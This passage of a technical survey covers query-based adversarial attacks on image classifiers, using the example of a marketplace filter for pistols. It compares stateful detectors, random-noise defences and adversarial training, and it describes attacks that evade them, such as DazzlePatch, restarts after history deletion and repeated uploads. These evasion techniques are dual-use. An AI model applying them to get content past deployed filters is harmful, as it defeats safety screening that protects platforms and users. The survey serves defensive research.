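In every row, at least one fully adapted attack succeeded on 99% or more of inputs. The designers of these defences had wrongly assumed that a rejected query gives the attacker nothing useful.

Attackers didn't need to adapt to the account-based defence that Feng and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10. Standard attacks succeeded on 98% to 100% of pictures, using 2 to 21 accounts each. The IIoT-SDA results are weaker evidence about real malware, because the researchers altered the grid of byte values that the detector reads and don't report checking whether a working program could produce the altered grid.

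Adapting the attacks to evade query tracking added little expense. On CIFAR-10, NES needed about 900 queries against an undefended model and 1,540 against Blacklight. HopSkipJump on ImageNet had the largest increase, which Feng and colleagues estimated would cost about $18 extra per picture.

They also tried to repair Blacklight. Lowering its threshold from 25 shared hashes out of 50 to about 15 raised false alarms from 0.2% to 0.9% of honest queries, but every attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time because its queries were spaced further apart. Other window and bin sizes left success rates at 80% or higher. Combining Blacklight with PIHA left them between 63% and 95%, and also raised more false alarms because either defence can reject an honest query.

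Papers on some later defences report that they withstand OARS. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity* reports that OARS never succeeded against its similarity check within 50,000 queries, but the evidence is weak. The test used only 20 pictures per data set, so an attack that succeeds on 14% of pictures would still fail on all 20 in about one test out of twenty. In the same experiment, OARS never succeeded against Blacklight on CIFAR-10, where Feng and colleagues report success rates of 82% and 98% for the same two attacks, so the attack was probably not running at full strength. The test also left out the defence's other check, which looks for drifting scores, so it doesn't show what happens when an attacker tries to hide the drift.

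The same paper identifies another weakness in Blacklight, which is that a fingerprint is only a quick approximation of how similar two pictures are. The researchers made queries that were close to one another but had fingerprints that did not match, and used them to find an adversarial example without first probing the defence at length.

### Queries that no longer look alike

The papers on GWAD, QPA and a newer defence, AdvQDet, had each reported a success rate of 0% for OARS. Ali, Azad and colleagues tested all three defences in *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2026), against attackers who could see the classifier's scores.

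GWAD and QPA failed against the ordinary Square Attack. GWAD recognises attacks by the angles between successive changes, and Park and colleagues had tested it on six attacks, but not on Square Attack. With an L-infinity limit of 0.05, Square Attack succeeded on more than 99% of 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, and GWAD flagged fewer than 1% of the queries. Even with a limit of 0.01, which is less than three brightness levels, it succeeded on 63.8%. These results contradict the assumption that a new attack would leave a pattern similar to the known ones.

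Li and colleagues, who developed QPA, had tested it on six attacks and adapted versions of them, but mostly with limits on the L2 norm. Ali and colleagues found that the L2 version of Square Attack succeeded on 1% of ImageNet images, while the L-infinity version succeeded on 32.5% in a single run. QPA flagged 98% of the queries in the L-infinity test, but it takes about 18 queries on average to detect Square Attack on ImageNet, and the attack can finish before then. A modified Square Attack that makes larger changes at each step succeeded on 59.5% in one run, and QPA flagged only 17% of its queries.

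*AdvQDet* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) was much harder to beat. It uses an image encoder trained on adversarially altered copies of the same picture to recognise their resemblance despite small changes. It compares each query with earlier ones from all users. If it finds a match, it can return the stored answer, which gives the attacker no new information. Wang and colleagues report that it detects more than 99% of attacks within five queries. OARS failed completely because only the first 3 of its 700 queries went undetected, which left it almost nothing to learn from.

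Ali and colleagues therefore designed a different attack, DazzlePatch, which exploits how researchers define a successful attack. The perturbation limit applies only to the final picture, so earlier queries can look like anything. DazzlePatch works on the middle of the picture and changes the surroundings with each query, so that the queries look like different photographs. It restores the original surroundings at the end. AdvQDet had relied on the assumption that the pictures sent in a search for a small change must resemble one another as a whole.

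The tests used 200 ImageNet pictures and up to 700 queries per run. They included restarts, in which the attacker waits until the service deletes its history and then tries again with different random choices. The table shows the cumulative share of pictures on which an attack succeeded.

| Perturbation limit | Restarts so far | Modified Square Attack | DazzlePatch | DazzlePatch against AdvQDet with random cropping |
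|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 14% | 21% | 11% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 23% | 34.5% | 20% |
| 0.05 | 9 | 24.5% | 39% | 21.5% |
| 0.07 | 15 | 31% | 54% | 35% |
| 0.09 | 21 | 49% | 75.5% | 49% |

The highest figure, 75.5%, counts every picture on which the attack succeeded at a limit of 0.05, 0.07 or 0.09. The original tests of AdvQDet used a limit of 0.05, so the comparable results are 39% with nine restarts and 21% without any. If the service cleared its history once a day, nine restarts would take nine days and 21 restarts would take three weeks. A limit of 0.09 allows each pixel value to change by about 23 brightness levels. Ali and colleagues say the objects remain easy to recognise, which is enough for someone selling a pistol but not for an attacker who needs the change to go unnoticed.

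The results for the modified Square Attack depend more on the classifier than on the defence. AdvQDet flagged 99.7% of the attack's queries, leaving about two unflagged per run, yet the attack still succeeded on almost half of the images. With so few useful answers, these successes were probably lucky guesses rather than the result of a search.

Random cropping restores some of the defence's effectiveness. The service cuts out a random part of each picture and enlarges it to full size, which often removes some of the changing surroundings and makes the unchanged middle easier to recognise. After nine restarts at 0.05, cropping raised the share of DazzlePatch's queries that AdvQDet flagged from 55% to 69% and cut the attack's success rate from 39% to 21.5%. In the final row, the success rate fell by 26.5 percentage points.

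Ali and colleagues recovered some of that loss by raising the budget to 5,000 queries and adjusting the attack to allow for cropping. Success in a single run at 0.05 rose from 11% to 17%. They didn't test an attacker who sees only labels, which is all a marketplace needs to reveal.

### Catching more searches means flagging more honest users

A defender can catch more varied queries by lowering the similarity threshold, but images from honest users also resemble one another. Ali and colleagues ran AdvQDet on photographs of German traffic signs and counted how often it matched a sign to one of a different kind. At a threshold of 0.90, it mismatched 99.5% of the signs for a speed limit of 80 and 16% of the stop signs. At a stricter 0.95, the rates were 73% and 0.5%. These mistakes are worse than ordinary false alarms because AdvQDet returns the answer stored for the matched image, so an honest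 customer may get the label of the wrong sign.

*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity* describes tuning Blacklight until it no longer flagged any harmless sequences of camera stills. This reduced its detections from all 100 attack sequences to 53 on CIFAR-10 and 41 on ImageNet.

Hooda and colleagues explain the trade-off with a simplified defence that sorts pixel values into bins and flags a query if every value falls into the same bin as in an earlier one. An attacker who adds normally distributed noise to a one-pixel picture escapes detection if the noise moves the pixel's value out of its bin. If the value starts in the middle of the bin, about 5% of queries escape when the noise's standard deviation is a quarter of the bin's width, 32% when it is half the width, and 62% when it is the full width. Wider bins would catch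 more of these queries, but more unrelated pictures would share a bin.

Their general theorem makes three assumptions:

- The attacker's probes are copies of one picture with normally distributed noise added independently to each pixel value.
- The defence flags a query if its encoding is within a fixed distance τ of an earlier one.
- The encoder distorts distances only to a limited extent. The distance between two encodings is always at least K_L times and at most K_U times the distance between the pictures.

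If M is the average distance between two ordinary pictures, the false-positive rate limits the threshold:

τ ≤ K_U × M / (1 − false-positive rate)

A larger threshold would include too many pairs of ordinary pictures. By the third assumption, any probe whose noise is longer than τ/K_L escapes detection, so the detection rate can't exceed the probability that the noise is shorter than that. Allowing more false positives raises this limit, and stronger noise lowers it.

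The third assumption is a serious restriction, because requiring K_L to be greater than zero means two different pictures can never have the same encoding. Blacklight violates this because it is designed to give near-copies the same fingerprint. A continuous encoder that reduces 3,072 pixel values to 256 numbers can't satisfy the condition either. The theorem therefore doesn't strictly apply to these defences, and the measurements by Hooda and colleagues are better evidence that the trade-off exists in practice.

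Stronger noise can also hinder the attacker, because widely spaced probes measure how the scores change across a large region, which may differ from the slope close to the picture. Hooda and colleagues found that directions estimated from such probes were less effective at pushing the classifier towards a mistake. A looser similarity threshold therefore forces an attacker to send less informative queries. But in tests by Feng and colleagues, this did not weaken the attack enough to protect the classifier. NES needed about 70% more queries on CIFAR-10 and still succeeded 99% of the time.

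### When both sides learn

So far, the attacker has adapted while the defence stayed the same. *The Adaptive Arms Race*, which first appeared in 2023 under another title, treats the contest as a repeated game in which either side can learn from the other's moves. The attacker learns better settings for a label-only attack and, where necessary, ways to disguise its queries. The defender learns how close a query must be to the last detected attack query before the defence flags it. Both use reinforcement learning, trying different choices and favouring those that earn a higher reward.

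When the defence flags a query, it returns the classifier's second most likely label instead of rejecting the query, so the attacker can't easily tell a detection from an ordinary answer.

The researchers tested two targeted attacks, HopSkipJump and a random search called BAGS, on 100 pairs of pictures. An attack succeeded if it found an adversarial example within an L2 distance of 3 using at most 5,000 queries. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 picture, that distance changes each pixel value by about 14 brightness levels. The table shows the CIFAR-10 results for a classifier without adversarial training.

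| Attacker | Defender | BAGS | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard settings | No defence | 5% | 100% |
| Learns | No defence | 100% | 100% |
| Standard settings | Fixed threshold | 0% | 7% |
| Learns | Fixed threshold | 93% | 85% |
| Standard settings | Learns | 0% | 0% |
| Learns | Keeps what it has learned | 30% | 2% |
| Keeps what it has learned | Learns again | 0% | 0% |
| Learns | Learns at the same time, best result for the attacker | 5% | 23% |
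| Learns | Learns at the same time, best result for the defender | 0% | 1% |

Against a fixed threshold, an attacker using reinforcement learning raised the success rate of BAGS from 0% to 93%, so a test with standard settings would have made the defence look almost perfect. The defence did far better when the defender also learned. Even when the attacker adapted last, the success rate was 30% for BAGS and 2% for HopSkipJump. On MNIST, the attacker gained more by adapting last, with success rates of 39% for BAGS and 36% for HopSkipJump. The best attack could do better than these figures, because reinforcement learning may not find it.

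The study also tested Blacklight with its rejections hidden from the attacker. OARS normally depends on seeing rejections, so it treated every unfavourable label as one. Its BAGS version succeeded only 1% of the time on CIFAR-10, but its HopSkipJump version reached 50%. The learning attacker reached 98% with BAGS and 78% with HopSkipJump. Hiding rejections therefore almost stopped the BAGS version of OARS but didn't protect Blacklight from an attacker who could learn without seeing them.

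A defence trained against one attack didn't always stop another. The trained defence stopped the BAGS version of OARS completely, but the HopSkipJump version still succeeded 50% of the time, as often as it did against Blacklight. Retraining the defence against OARS cut that success rate to 5%. An operator facing an unfamiliar attack could therefore have little protection until they identify the attack, simulate it and retrain the defence against it.

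Returning the second most likely label could also let a flagged picture of a pistol through as a "chair". Feng and colleagues similarly argue that random answers could give an attacker a wrong label for an unchanged picture.

The effect on honest users looked small in these experiments. Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 queries fell from 91.7% to 91.4% at worst, or about 3,000 extra wrong labels per million. But those queries were separate pictures with some noise added, so the experiments didn't test honest users who send similar images, such as photographs of identical chairs or a stream of camera stills. The attacker also sent about half of all queries, and only one attack ran at a time. Attack queries would be far rarer on a real marketplace, where a threshold learned in these experiments could easily flag more honest sellers than attackers.

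## Does adding randomness to the model's answers stop the search?

A defender can make every answer slightly random, so that the same picture scores 0.692 for "pistol" on one upload and 0.709 on the next. If the score falls from 0.700 to 0.698 after the attacker changes the picture, the attacker can't tell whether the change or the randomness caused the fall.

The defender can add faint noise to the picture before classifying it or to the numbers that pass between the network's layers, or pick one of several models at random for each query. All three methods can change the label of a picture near the decision boundary, so they also affect attackers who see only labels, unlike defences that alter only the scores, such as the random scaling that Dashtbani and colleagues propose.

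### Why small steps suffer most

In the earlier example with two pixel values, the margin is 0.5 − 0.1·x1 − 0.2·x2. If the service adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each pixel value, the margin varies with a standard deviation of √(0.1² + 0.2²), or about 0.22. An attacker compares two queries, each with its own noise, so the difference between their margins has a standard deviation √2 times as large, about 0.32. Raising x1 by 1 lowers the true margin by only 0.1, which noise of that size can easily hide.

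| Increase in x1 | True fall in the margin | Chance that the reported margin rises instead |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 49% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 38% |
| 3 | 0.3 | 17% |
| 10 | 1 | 0.1% |

With the smallest step, the attacker might as well toss a coin. The largest step is hardly affected.

In *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2021), Qin, Fan and colleagues analyse this ratio for attacks that estimate gradients. They prove an upper limit on the queries needed for the search to converge. The limit grows with (ν/μ + 0.71)², where ν is the size of the noise and μ is the size of the attacker's probes. Compared with no noise, noise as large as the probes multiplies the limit by about 6, and noise ten times as large multiplies it by about 230. An attack may need fewer queries than this upper limit, so the defender can't treat it as a guaranteed minimum.

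An attacker can use larger probes, but these measure the slope less accurately, as they do against stateful defences. In the ImageNet experiments, raising the probe size of NES from 0.01 to 0.05 increased its failure rate from 5.1% to 22.8%. Noise probably affects Square Attack less than NES because Square Attack starts with large squares.

### Noise in the picture

Qin and colleagues studied Random Noise Defense (RND), which adds fresh noise to every query. They tested it against attacks with an L-infinity limit of 0.05 and at most 10,000 queries. The attackers could adjust their probe size and average up to ten answers per picture. In the table, noise of 0.02 is about 5 brightness levels and 0.05 is about 13. The query counts are averages over successful attacks only.

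| Data set and defence | Ordinary accuracy | NES: success | NES: queries | Square Attack: success | Square Attack: queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, none | 96.6% | 99% | 466 | 98% | 137 |
| CIFAR-10, noise of 0.02 | 93.6% | 95% | 843 | 88% | 762 |
| CIFAR-10, noise of 0.05 and extra training | 92.4% | 48% | 2,806 | 62% | 1,207 |
| ImageNet, none | 74.9% | 100% | 1,032 | 100% | 77 |
| ImageNet, noise of 0.02 | 73.0% | 76% | 3,042 | 90% | 82 |
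| ImageNet, noise of 0.05 and extra training | 71.2% | 58% | 2,489 | 85% | 1,010 |

The extra training uses noisy pictures so that the network can tolerate stronger noise. This training helped a lot against NES, but Square Attack still succeeded on 85% of ImageNet pictures. Noise worked better when Qin and colleagues combined it with adversarial training, and it cut Square Attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 from 50% to 27%.

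In *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, Byun, Go and Kim (2021) argue for fainter noise, which reduces accuracy less. At a strength of 0.01, accuracy fell from 91.3% to 90.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 76.1% to 75.5% on ImageNet. But Qin and colleagues found that NES almost never failed on CIFAR-10 when its probes were as large as noise of that strength. A test that uses only tiny probes therefore makes faint noise look much more protective than it is.

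### Noise inside the network

Nguyen, Lao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks*, add the noise to a network's internal features instead. They compare how sensitive the margin is to changes in those features and to changes in the pixels. Sensitivity to the features, relative to the pixels, grew as a picture got closer to being misclassified, so the noise should mislead the attacker more as the attack progresses.

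They compared the two kinds of noise at strengths that reduced accuracy by about the same amount. The table shows ordinary accuracy on ImageNet, followed by accuracy after 10,000 queries of Square Attack.

| Network | No defence | Noise in the picture | Noise in the features |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 74.2%, 0.0% | 71.4%, 17.8% | 71.2%, 22.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 80.4%, 0.2% | 78.5%, 39.8% | 78.4%, 41.5% |
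| ViT | 79.2%, 0.0% | 77.1%, 60.9% | 77.2%, 62.9% |
| DeiT | 82.0%, 0.0% | 79.6%, 66.0% | 79.8%, 69.0% |

Feature noise was better in every row, but by less than five percentage points. The choice of network mattered far more. The transformers DeiT and ViT kept most of their accuracy, while VGG19 lost most of its accuracy with either kind of noise.

Noise also worked against SignFlip, a label-only attack. On a CIFAR-10 network, SignFlip reduced accuracy to 20.5% without a defence and to 20.4% with Adversarial Attack on Attackers, which alters only the scores. With noise added to the input image, accuracy under attack was 85.5%. However, these attackers did not adjust for the noise and sent each query only once.

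### Averaging repeated answers

The obvious reply to a random answer is to ask again. Suppose the service returns the right label for a certain picture 70% of the time. The attacker submits the picture n times and takes the majority. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent outcomes, limits the chance that the majority is wrong. If p is the probability of the right label,

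chance of a wrong majority ≤ exp(−2n(p − ½)²)

With p = 0.7, the right-hand side is exp(−0.08n), which falls to 1% when n is ln(100)/0.08, or about 57.6. So 58 repeats are enough. The inequality overestimates the number needed, and an exact calculation gives 31.

| How often the right label appears | Repeats that Hoeffding's inequality requires |
|---|---|
| 90% | 15 |
| 70% | 58 |
| 55% | 922 |
| 51% | 23,026 |

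An attacker therefore needs the most repeats per query near the decision boundary, where label-only attacks send most of their queries. At the boundary itself, where two labels are equally likely, no number of repeats can settle which one is right.

An attacker who sees scores can average them instead. Nguyen and colleagues tested this on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-50, and the table shows the model's accuracy after Square Attack.

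| Answers averaged per picture | Total queries | Noise in the picture | Noise in the features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 52.9% | 54.5% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 35.0% | 37.3% |
| 10 | 10,000 | 13.3% | 21.1% |

Averaging helped Square Attack even when the attack could take only a tenth as many steps. It helped NES much less. When Qin and colleagues averaged ten answers within a fixed budget of 10,000 queries, NES's success on ImageNet fell from 24% to 22%, probably because the attack could take fewer steps.

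Byun and colleagues rightly object that the average of many noisy scores isn't the score of the noise-free picture. If a score is the square of a single pixel value, for example, adding noise to the pixel raises the average score by the variance of the noise. This difference doesn't help the defender much, because the attacker has to fool the service as it runs, with the noise included, and the average describes how that service scores the picture.

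### An attack built for unreliable labels

HopSkipJump is fragile when labels are unreliable, because one wrong answer in a binary search sends it into the wrong half of the line, and it never returns to the other half. *PopSkipJump* (Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause, 2021) adapts the attack to classifiers with randomized outputs.

Their attack treats the boundary as gradual, assuming that the probability of the original label follows an S-shaped curve along the line between the altered picture and the original. After every answer, it updates its estimates of the curve's centre and steepness and of the general level of noise. It then calculates how many probes it needs to estimate the boundary's normal as accurately as HopSkipJump would without noise. It also uses much longer probes, more than a thousand times as long on CIFAR-10, because noise would hide the effect of tiny ones.

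PopSkipJump can work from noisy answers without settling the label of each probe. Suppose 30% of answers are wrong, wherever the probe lies. In HopSkipJump's sum, 70% of the probes push the estimate the right way and 30% push it the wrong way, so the useful part shrinks to 40% of its normal size while the random sideways error stays the same. The attacker therefore needs 1/0.4², or 6.25, times as many probes to get the same accuracy. Repeating every probe 58 times to settle its label would take far more queries.

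The researchers tested the attack on 500 MNIST digits and replaced some of the classifier's labels at random. Each cell gives the median L2 distance, followed by the median number of queries.

| Labels replaced | HopSkipJump | HopSkipJump, majority of three | PopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.61; 12,844 | 0.59; 38,532 | 0.60; 14,270 |
| 5% | 2.16; 13,333 | 0.75; 42,009 | 0.63; 17,856 |
| 10% | 3.67; 13,108 | 1.32; 40,813 | 0.65; 17,931 |

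With 10% of labels replaced, PopSkipJump needed 26% more queries than without noise and found changes of nearly the same size. Stronger noise required many more queries, up to a million for some attacks. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues conclude that the random defences they tested add almost no robustness to label-only attacks. That conclusion is fair for the size of the change, but the extra queries would matter to an attacker who can make only a limited number.

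The distances also make the attack look slightly better than it is, because the researchers used the model's true probabilities to move each result exactly onto the boundary before measuring the distance. A real attacker can't do this and would need further queries to check that the final picture works reliably.

### Adding noise only to doubtful pictures

Noise strong enough to hinder PopSkipJump also causes mistakes on ordinary pictures. Zimmer, Andreina and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Gap*, reduce these mistakes by adding noise only when the classifier's top score is below a threshold. A label-only attack has to reach the decision boundary, where two classes tie and so neither can score above 50%. Most ordinary pictures score much higher. On CIFAR-10, 90% of correctly classified pictures scored above 90%. The method needs no retraining.

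They tested PopSkipJump on CIFAR-10 with 20,000 queries, an L2 limit of 3 and noise of 0.05.

| When the service adds noise | Ordinary accuracy | PopSkipJump's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 95% | 53% |
| Confidence below 80% | 94% | 41% |
| Confidence below 97% | 87% | 36% |
| Always | 82% | 29% |

A threshold of 80% gave half the protection of constant noise but lowered accuracy by only one percentage point instead of 13. But each success rate comes from only 100 pictures, so the fall from 53% to 41% could be partly luck, especially because the researchers tried many combinations of settings.

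On ImageNet, however, adding constant noise of 0.05 reduced PopSkipJump's failure rate from 97% of pictures to 91%. Zimmer and colleagues explain that with a thousand classes, noise can easily flip a label by itself, which helps an attacker who will accept any wrong label. They also tried the threshold with JPEG compression, which involves no randomness. This combination raised accuracy against the label-only attack SurFree on ImageNet from 61% to 82%, while accuracy on unattacked pictures fell by one point.

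### One lucky answer can be enough

The marketplace seller needs only one accepted upload, so the picture doesn't have to fool the classifier most of the time. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, point out that a randomized classifier is vulnerable to someone who keeps submitting the same input. If it answers correctly with probability p each time, the probability that it answers correctly N times in a row is p to the power N.

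If the classifier correctly refuses a photograph with probability p = 0.7 on each upload, a seller who uploads it ten times has a 97% chance of getting at least one wrong answer. Even for an unaltered photograph that the classifier refuses 99% of the time, the chance of at least one mistake in 100 uploads is 63%. A classifier without randomness would refuse the unaltered photograph every time.

*Random transformations to improve mitigation of query-based black-box attacks* (Ali, Azad and colleagues, 2025) shows how much this can matter. The researchers tested an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network against a Square Attack that averaged 50 answers at each step and used up to 500,000 queries. After every step, they checked whether the picture fooled the service. In one version of the test, the service classified a single randomly altered copy of the picture, and in the other it took a vote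 over 50 copies.

| Random change | Accuracy under attack, one copy | Accuracy under attack, vote over 50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.1% | 36.1% |
| Noise | 37.4% | 46.1% |
| Cropping and resizing | 26.4% | 48.4% |
| Rotation by up to 10 degrees | 39.0% | 49.8% |

With a single copy, noise added almost nothing to the network's own robustness, and random cropping made it worse. The attacker had up to 10,000 chances at a lucky answer. Voting removes most of the luck, and accuracy under attack rose in all three cases. (Randomized smoothing uses a similar vote to prove how far a label holds.)

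Voting takes up to 50 times as much computation per query. The test also favoured the defence, because the attacker learned from answers to individual copies. A real service would return the result of the vote, which varies less and could be easier for the attacker to learn from.

### Noise fixed by a secret key

A service can keep the noise but make it repeatable. It combines a secret key with the picture to produce a seed, and uses the seed to generate the noise. The same file then always gets the same noise and the same answer, but an attacker without the key can't predict the noise. The attacker learns no more from averaging 58 identical uploads than from sending one, and can't get a refused photograph accepted by resending it. Honest sellers also benefit from getting the same result each time they send a file.

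The attacker can get around this by changing one pixel by one brightness level before each repeat. Without noise, the classifier would treat these copies almost identically, but each has a new seed, so the attacker can average the answers as before. They can also keep making copies until the noise happens to produce the answer they want.

The defender could give near-copies the same noise, for instance by calculating the seed from a coarse version of the picture. But shared noise cancels out when the attacker compares two near-copies. In the two-pixel example, with the same noise on both queries, raising x1 by 1 always lowers the reported margin by exactly 0.1. In a real network the cancellation is only approximate, but the attacker still gets a usable slope. If the noise differs between near-copies, the attacker can average it out. Keyed noise can therefore stop an attacker from gaining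 by repeating the same query, but it works better alongside a stateful defence that detects near-copies.

Lucas and colleagues tested a simpler form of fixed noise, whose seed was not secret and did not depend on the picture. One of their tests used DiffPure, which adds noise to a picture and then removes it with an image-generating model. Under a white-box attack, accuracy was 88% with fresh noise, 67% with the same noise every time and 83% with two alternating patterns. Three patterns did as well as fresh noise. Most of DiffPure's protection evidently comes from cleaning the picture. The test is weak evidence about query attacks, in which noise shared by all pictures would largely cancel out.

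### Switching among several models

Choosing a model at random for each query has much the same effect as strong noise. Two models may disagree about a picture near the boundary, so the attacker can't tell whether the score fell because of the latest change or because a different model answered. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues treat answers from changing classifiers as another kind of random label. They also tested dropout, which switches off random parts of a network, much like choosing at random from many similar models. PopSkipJump found changes of nearly the same size at every dropout rate they tried, but needed more queries at higher rates.

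Random switching also lets an attacker reach the weakest model. Suppose the service has three models and a picture fools only one of them. A seller who uploads it ten times has a 98% chance of reaching that model at least once. If the service ran all three models and refused any picture that at least one of them labelled "pistol", it would refuse this picture every time. This defence takes three times as much computation and refuses more legitimate pictures.

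Switching between models does not stop a picture that fools all of them, and models trained on similar data often share weaknesses, which is why transfer attacks work. Byun and colleagues note that transfer becomes less reliable when the training methods and architectures differ, so a defender gains more from a few very different models than from many copies of one design. Moving-target defences for malware detectors have the same limit.

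### What the noise leaves in place

Randomness makes adversarial examples harder to find but doesn't remove them. Nguyen and colleagues assume in their analysis that the noisy answers average out to the original model's. If so, every picture that fools the original also fools the noisy version on average. Stronger noise can shift the decision boundary, but it also causes more mistakes on ordinary pictures.

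How much the extra queries hinder an attacker depends on what the service charges and how many queries it allows. In the MNIST test with 10% of labels replaced, PopSkipJump needed 3,661 more queries than it did without noise. Those queries would cost less than $4 at $1 per 1,000, but they would take about a year on a marketplace that allows ten uploads a day.

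## Does a more robust image classifier leave the attacker less to find?

False scores, query tracking and random noise all obstruct the attacker's search, but they leave most adversarial examples in place. An attacker who gets past these defences, or who searches on a private copy of the model, can still find those examples. A defender can instead try to move the decision boundary away from real pictures, so that every attacker has to make a larger change to the picture, whatever they know about the model and however many queries they can send.

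Vassilev and colleagues list three approaches that have withstood serious attempts to break them. Adversarial training moves the decision boundary further from the pictures but doesn't guarantee how far. Randomized smoothing and formal verification prove that the label can't change within some distance of a picture, though formal verification is still hard to scale to large networks.

### Training on adversarial examples

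Ordinary training adjusts a network's parameters, θ, to reduce its loss, a number that is high when the correct label gets a low score. Adversarial training reduces the loss on the worst version of each picture that an attacker could make. *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review with a testing tool, credits Madry and co-workers with the standard form, a min-max problem:

minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

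Here x is a training image, y is its correct label, L is the loss, and δ is a perturbation no larger than ε. The inner maximization is an attack, and the outer minimization is the training.

Suppose a classifier sees only two pixel values and returns "pistol" when x1 + 3·x2 − 5 is positive. One training picture of a pistol is (4, 2), which gives 5. The loss is zero if the label is correct, and otherwise it is the amount by which the result falls below zero. Ordinary training changes nothing here, because the label is already correct. If the attacker may change each value by up to 1.5, one step of adversarial training goes like this:

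1. The defender finds the change that raises the loss most. Lowering both values by 1.5 gives (2.5, 0.5), where the result is −1 and the loss is 1.
2. The defender keeps the correct label, "pistol", and calculates how each parameter affects the loss on this altered picture.
3. The defender moves each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weights go from 1 and 3 to 1.25 and 3.05, and the constant goes from −5 to −4.9.

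This step increases the L-infinity distance from the original picture to the boundary from 1.25 to 1.44. A second step increases it to 1.61, so no permitted change can alter the label. The first weight grows five times as much as the second because the attack leaves 2.5 of the first pixel value but only 0.5 of the second. Adversarial training therefore makes the classifier rely more on evidence that an attacker can't easily remove. It also discards faint cues that help classify unaltered pictures, which is one explanation for the classifier's lower accuracy on them.

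No simple formula gives the worst change for a deep network, so the defender approximates it with projected gradient descent. The standard methods in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) use ten gradient steps per picture. Each gradient step takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step, so training takes roughly 11 times as much computation as usual. Ten steps may also miss the worst change, which leaves the network exposed to stronger attacks.

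Longer training can even make the network less robust. In the same work, a ResNet-18's accuracy on attacked test pictures jumped when the learning rate first fell, after 100 passes through the data, and then declined as training continued. A defender therefore has to measure robustness during training and keep the most robust version.

### How much accuracy robustness costs

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks models by robust accuracy, the share of test pictures that a model still labels correctly after an attack within a fixed limit. It uses AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that need no tuning. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares all 186 adversarially trained models on the leaderboard with ordinary ones. The table shows the most robust model in each test and the average loss of accuracy on unaltered pictures. The average covers only models for which Bunzel had a figure for exactly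 the same architecture without adversarial training. CIFAR-100 contains small photographs in 100 classes.

| Test and permitted change | Best model: ordinary accuracy | Best model: robust accuracy | Average loss of ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity, 8 brightness levels | 93.6% | 75.3% | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, L2 of 0.5 | 95.5% | 87.3% | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity, 8 levels | 75.1% | 44.8% | 14.0 points |
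| ImageNet, L-infinity, 4 levels | 78.8% | 62.1% | 8.5 points |

These models led the leaderboard in July 2026, although its newest model dates from 2024. They are far more robust than an undefended CIFAR-10 network, whose accuracy Square Attack alone cut to 0.09% with the same limit of 8 levels. But under the L-infinity limits, AutoAttack still finds adversarial examples for about a fifth of the pictures that the best CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models label correctly.

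Bunzel also gives a higher average loss for CIFAR-100, 17.5 points, which includes architectures with only an approximate baseline. That figure is probably too high, because the baseline for the leading model works out at 95.34%, the accuracy Bunzel lists for a similar network on the much easier CIFAR-10.

The loss of ordinary accuracy has shrunk over time. Robust ImageNet models from 2019 averaged 62.6% ordinary accuracy, compared with 77.4% for those from 2024. A marketplace filter that recognises only a few forbidden objects might lose less than an ImageNet model, since the loss is much smaller on CIFAR-10 than on CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes. But a loss of two percentage points would still mean 20,000 more mistakes per million uploads, nearly all of them affecting honest sellers.

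### What query attacks still find

In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) tested 13 black-box attacks on 5,000 ImageNet photographs, with changes to each pixel limited to 4 brightness levels. Eleven succeeded more than 40% of the time against an ordinary ResNet-50, but none reached 17% against an adversarially trained one. The next table compares two of the query attacks with AutoAttack, which has full access to the model.

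| Adversarially trained network | AutoAttack | Square Attack, scores | SignFlip, labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 50.5% | 20.6% | 4.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 43.8% | 16.1% | 4.3% |
| WideResNet-50 | 42.9% | 15.1% | 3.8% |
| Swin-L, with much heavier training | 26.0% | 8.7% | 1.7% |

Robust accuracy under AutoAttack is thus a cautious estimate of a network's accuracy under query attacks. The SignFlip column is weaker evidence, because SignFlip was one of the two attacks that also did badly against the ordinary network, and a better label-only attack could find more adversarial examples.

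*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* reports that DPAttack with a fixed block size found more adversarial images, but with larger changes, in tests with 1,000 queries against an adversarially trained WideResNet-50.

| Permitted L-infinity change | In brightness levels | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 8 | 28% | 92 |
| 0.05 | 13 | 50.5% | 73 |
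| 0.08 | 20 | 73.5% | 40 |
| 0.10 | 26 | 87% | 26 |

Even the smallest of these changes is about twice the leaderboard's limit for ImageNet. The protection weakens quickly beyond that limit, and a marketplace seller has no reason to stay within it as long as buyers can recognise the pistol. Adversarial training is more useful against an attacker whose changes have to go unnoticed by people.

Published robust models can also help attackers by serving as substitutes for the target. The BASES attack builds adversarial examples on a group of substitute models and uses queries to the target to set each one's weight. When Djilani and colleagues gave it robust substitutes instead of ordinary ones, its success rate against Swin-L rose from 1.3% to 12.6%.

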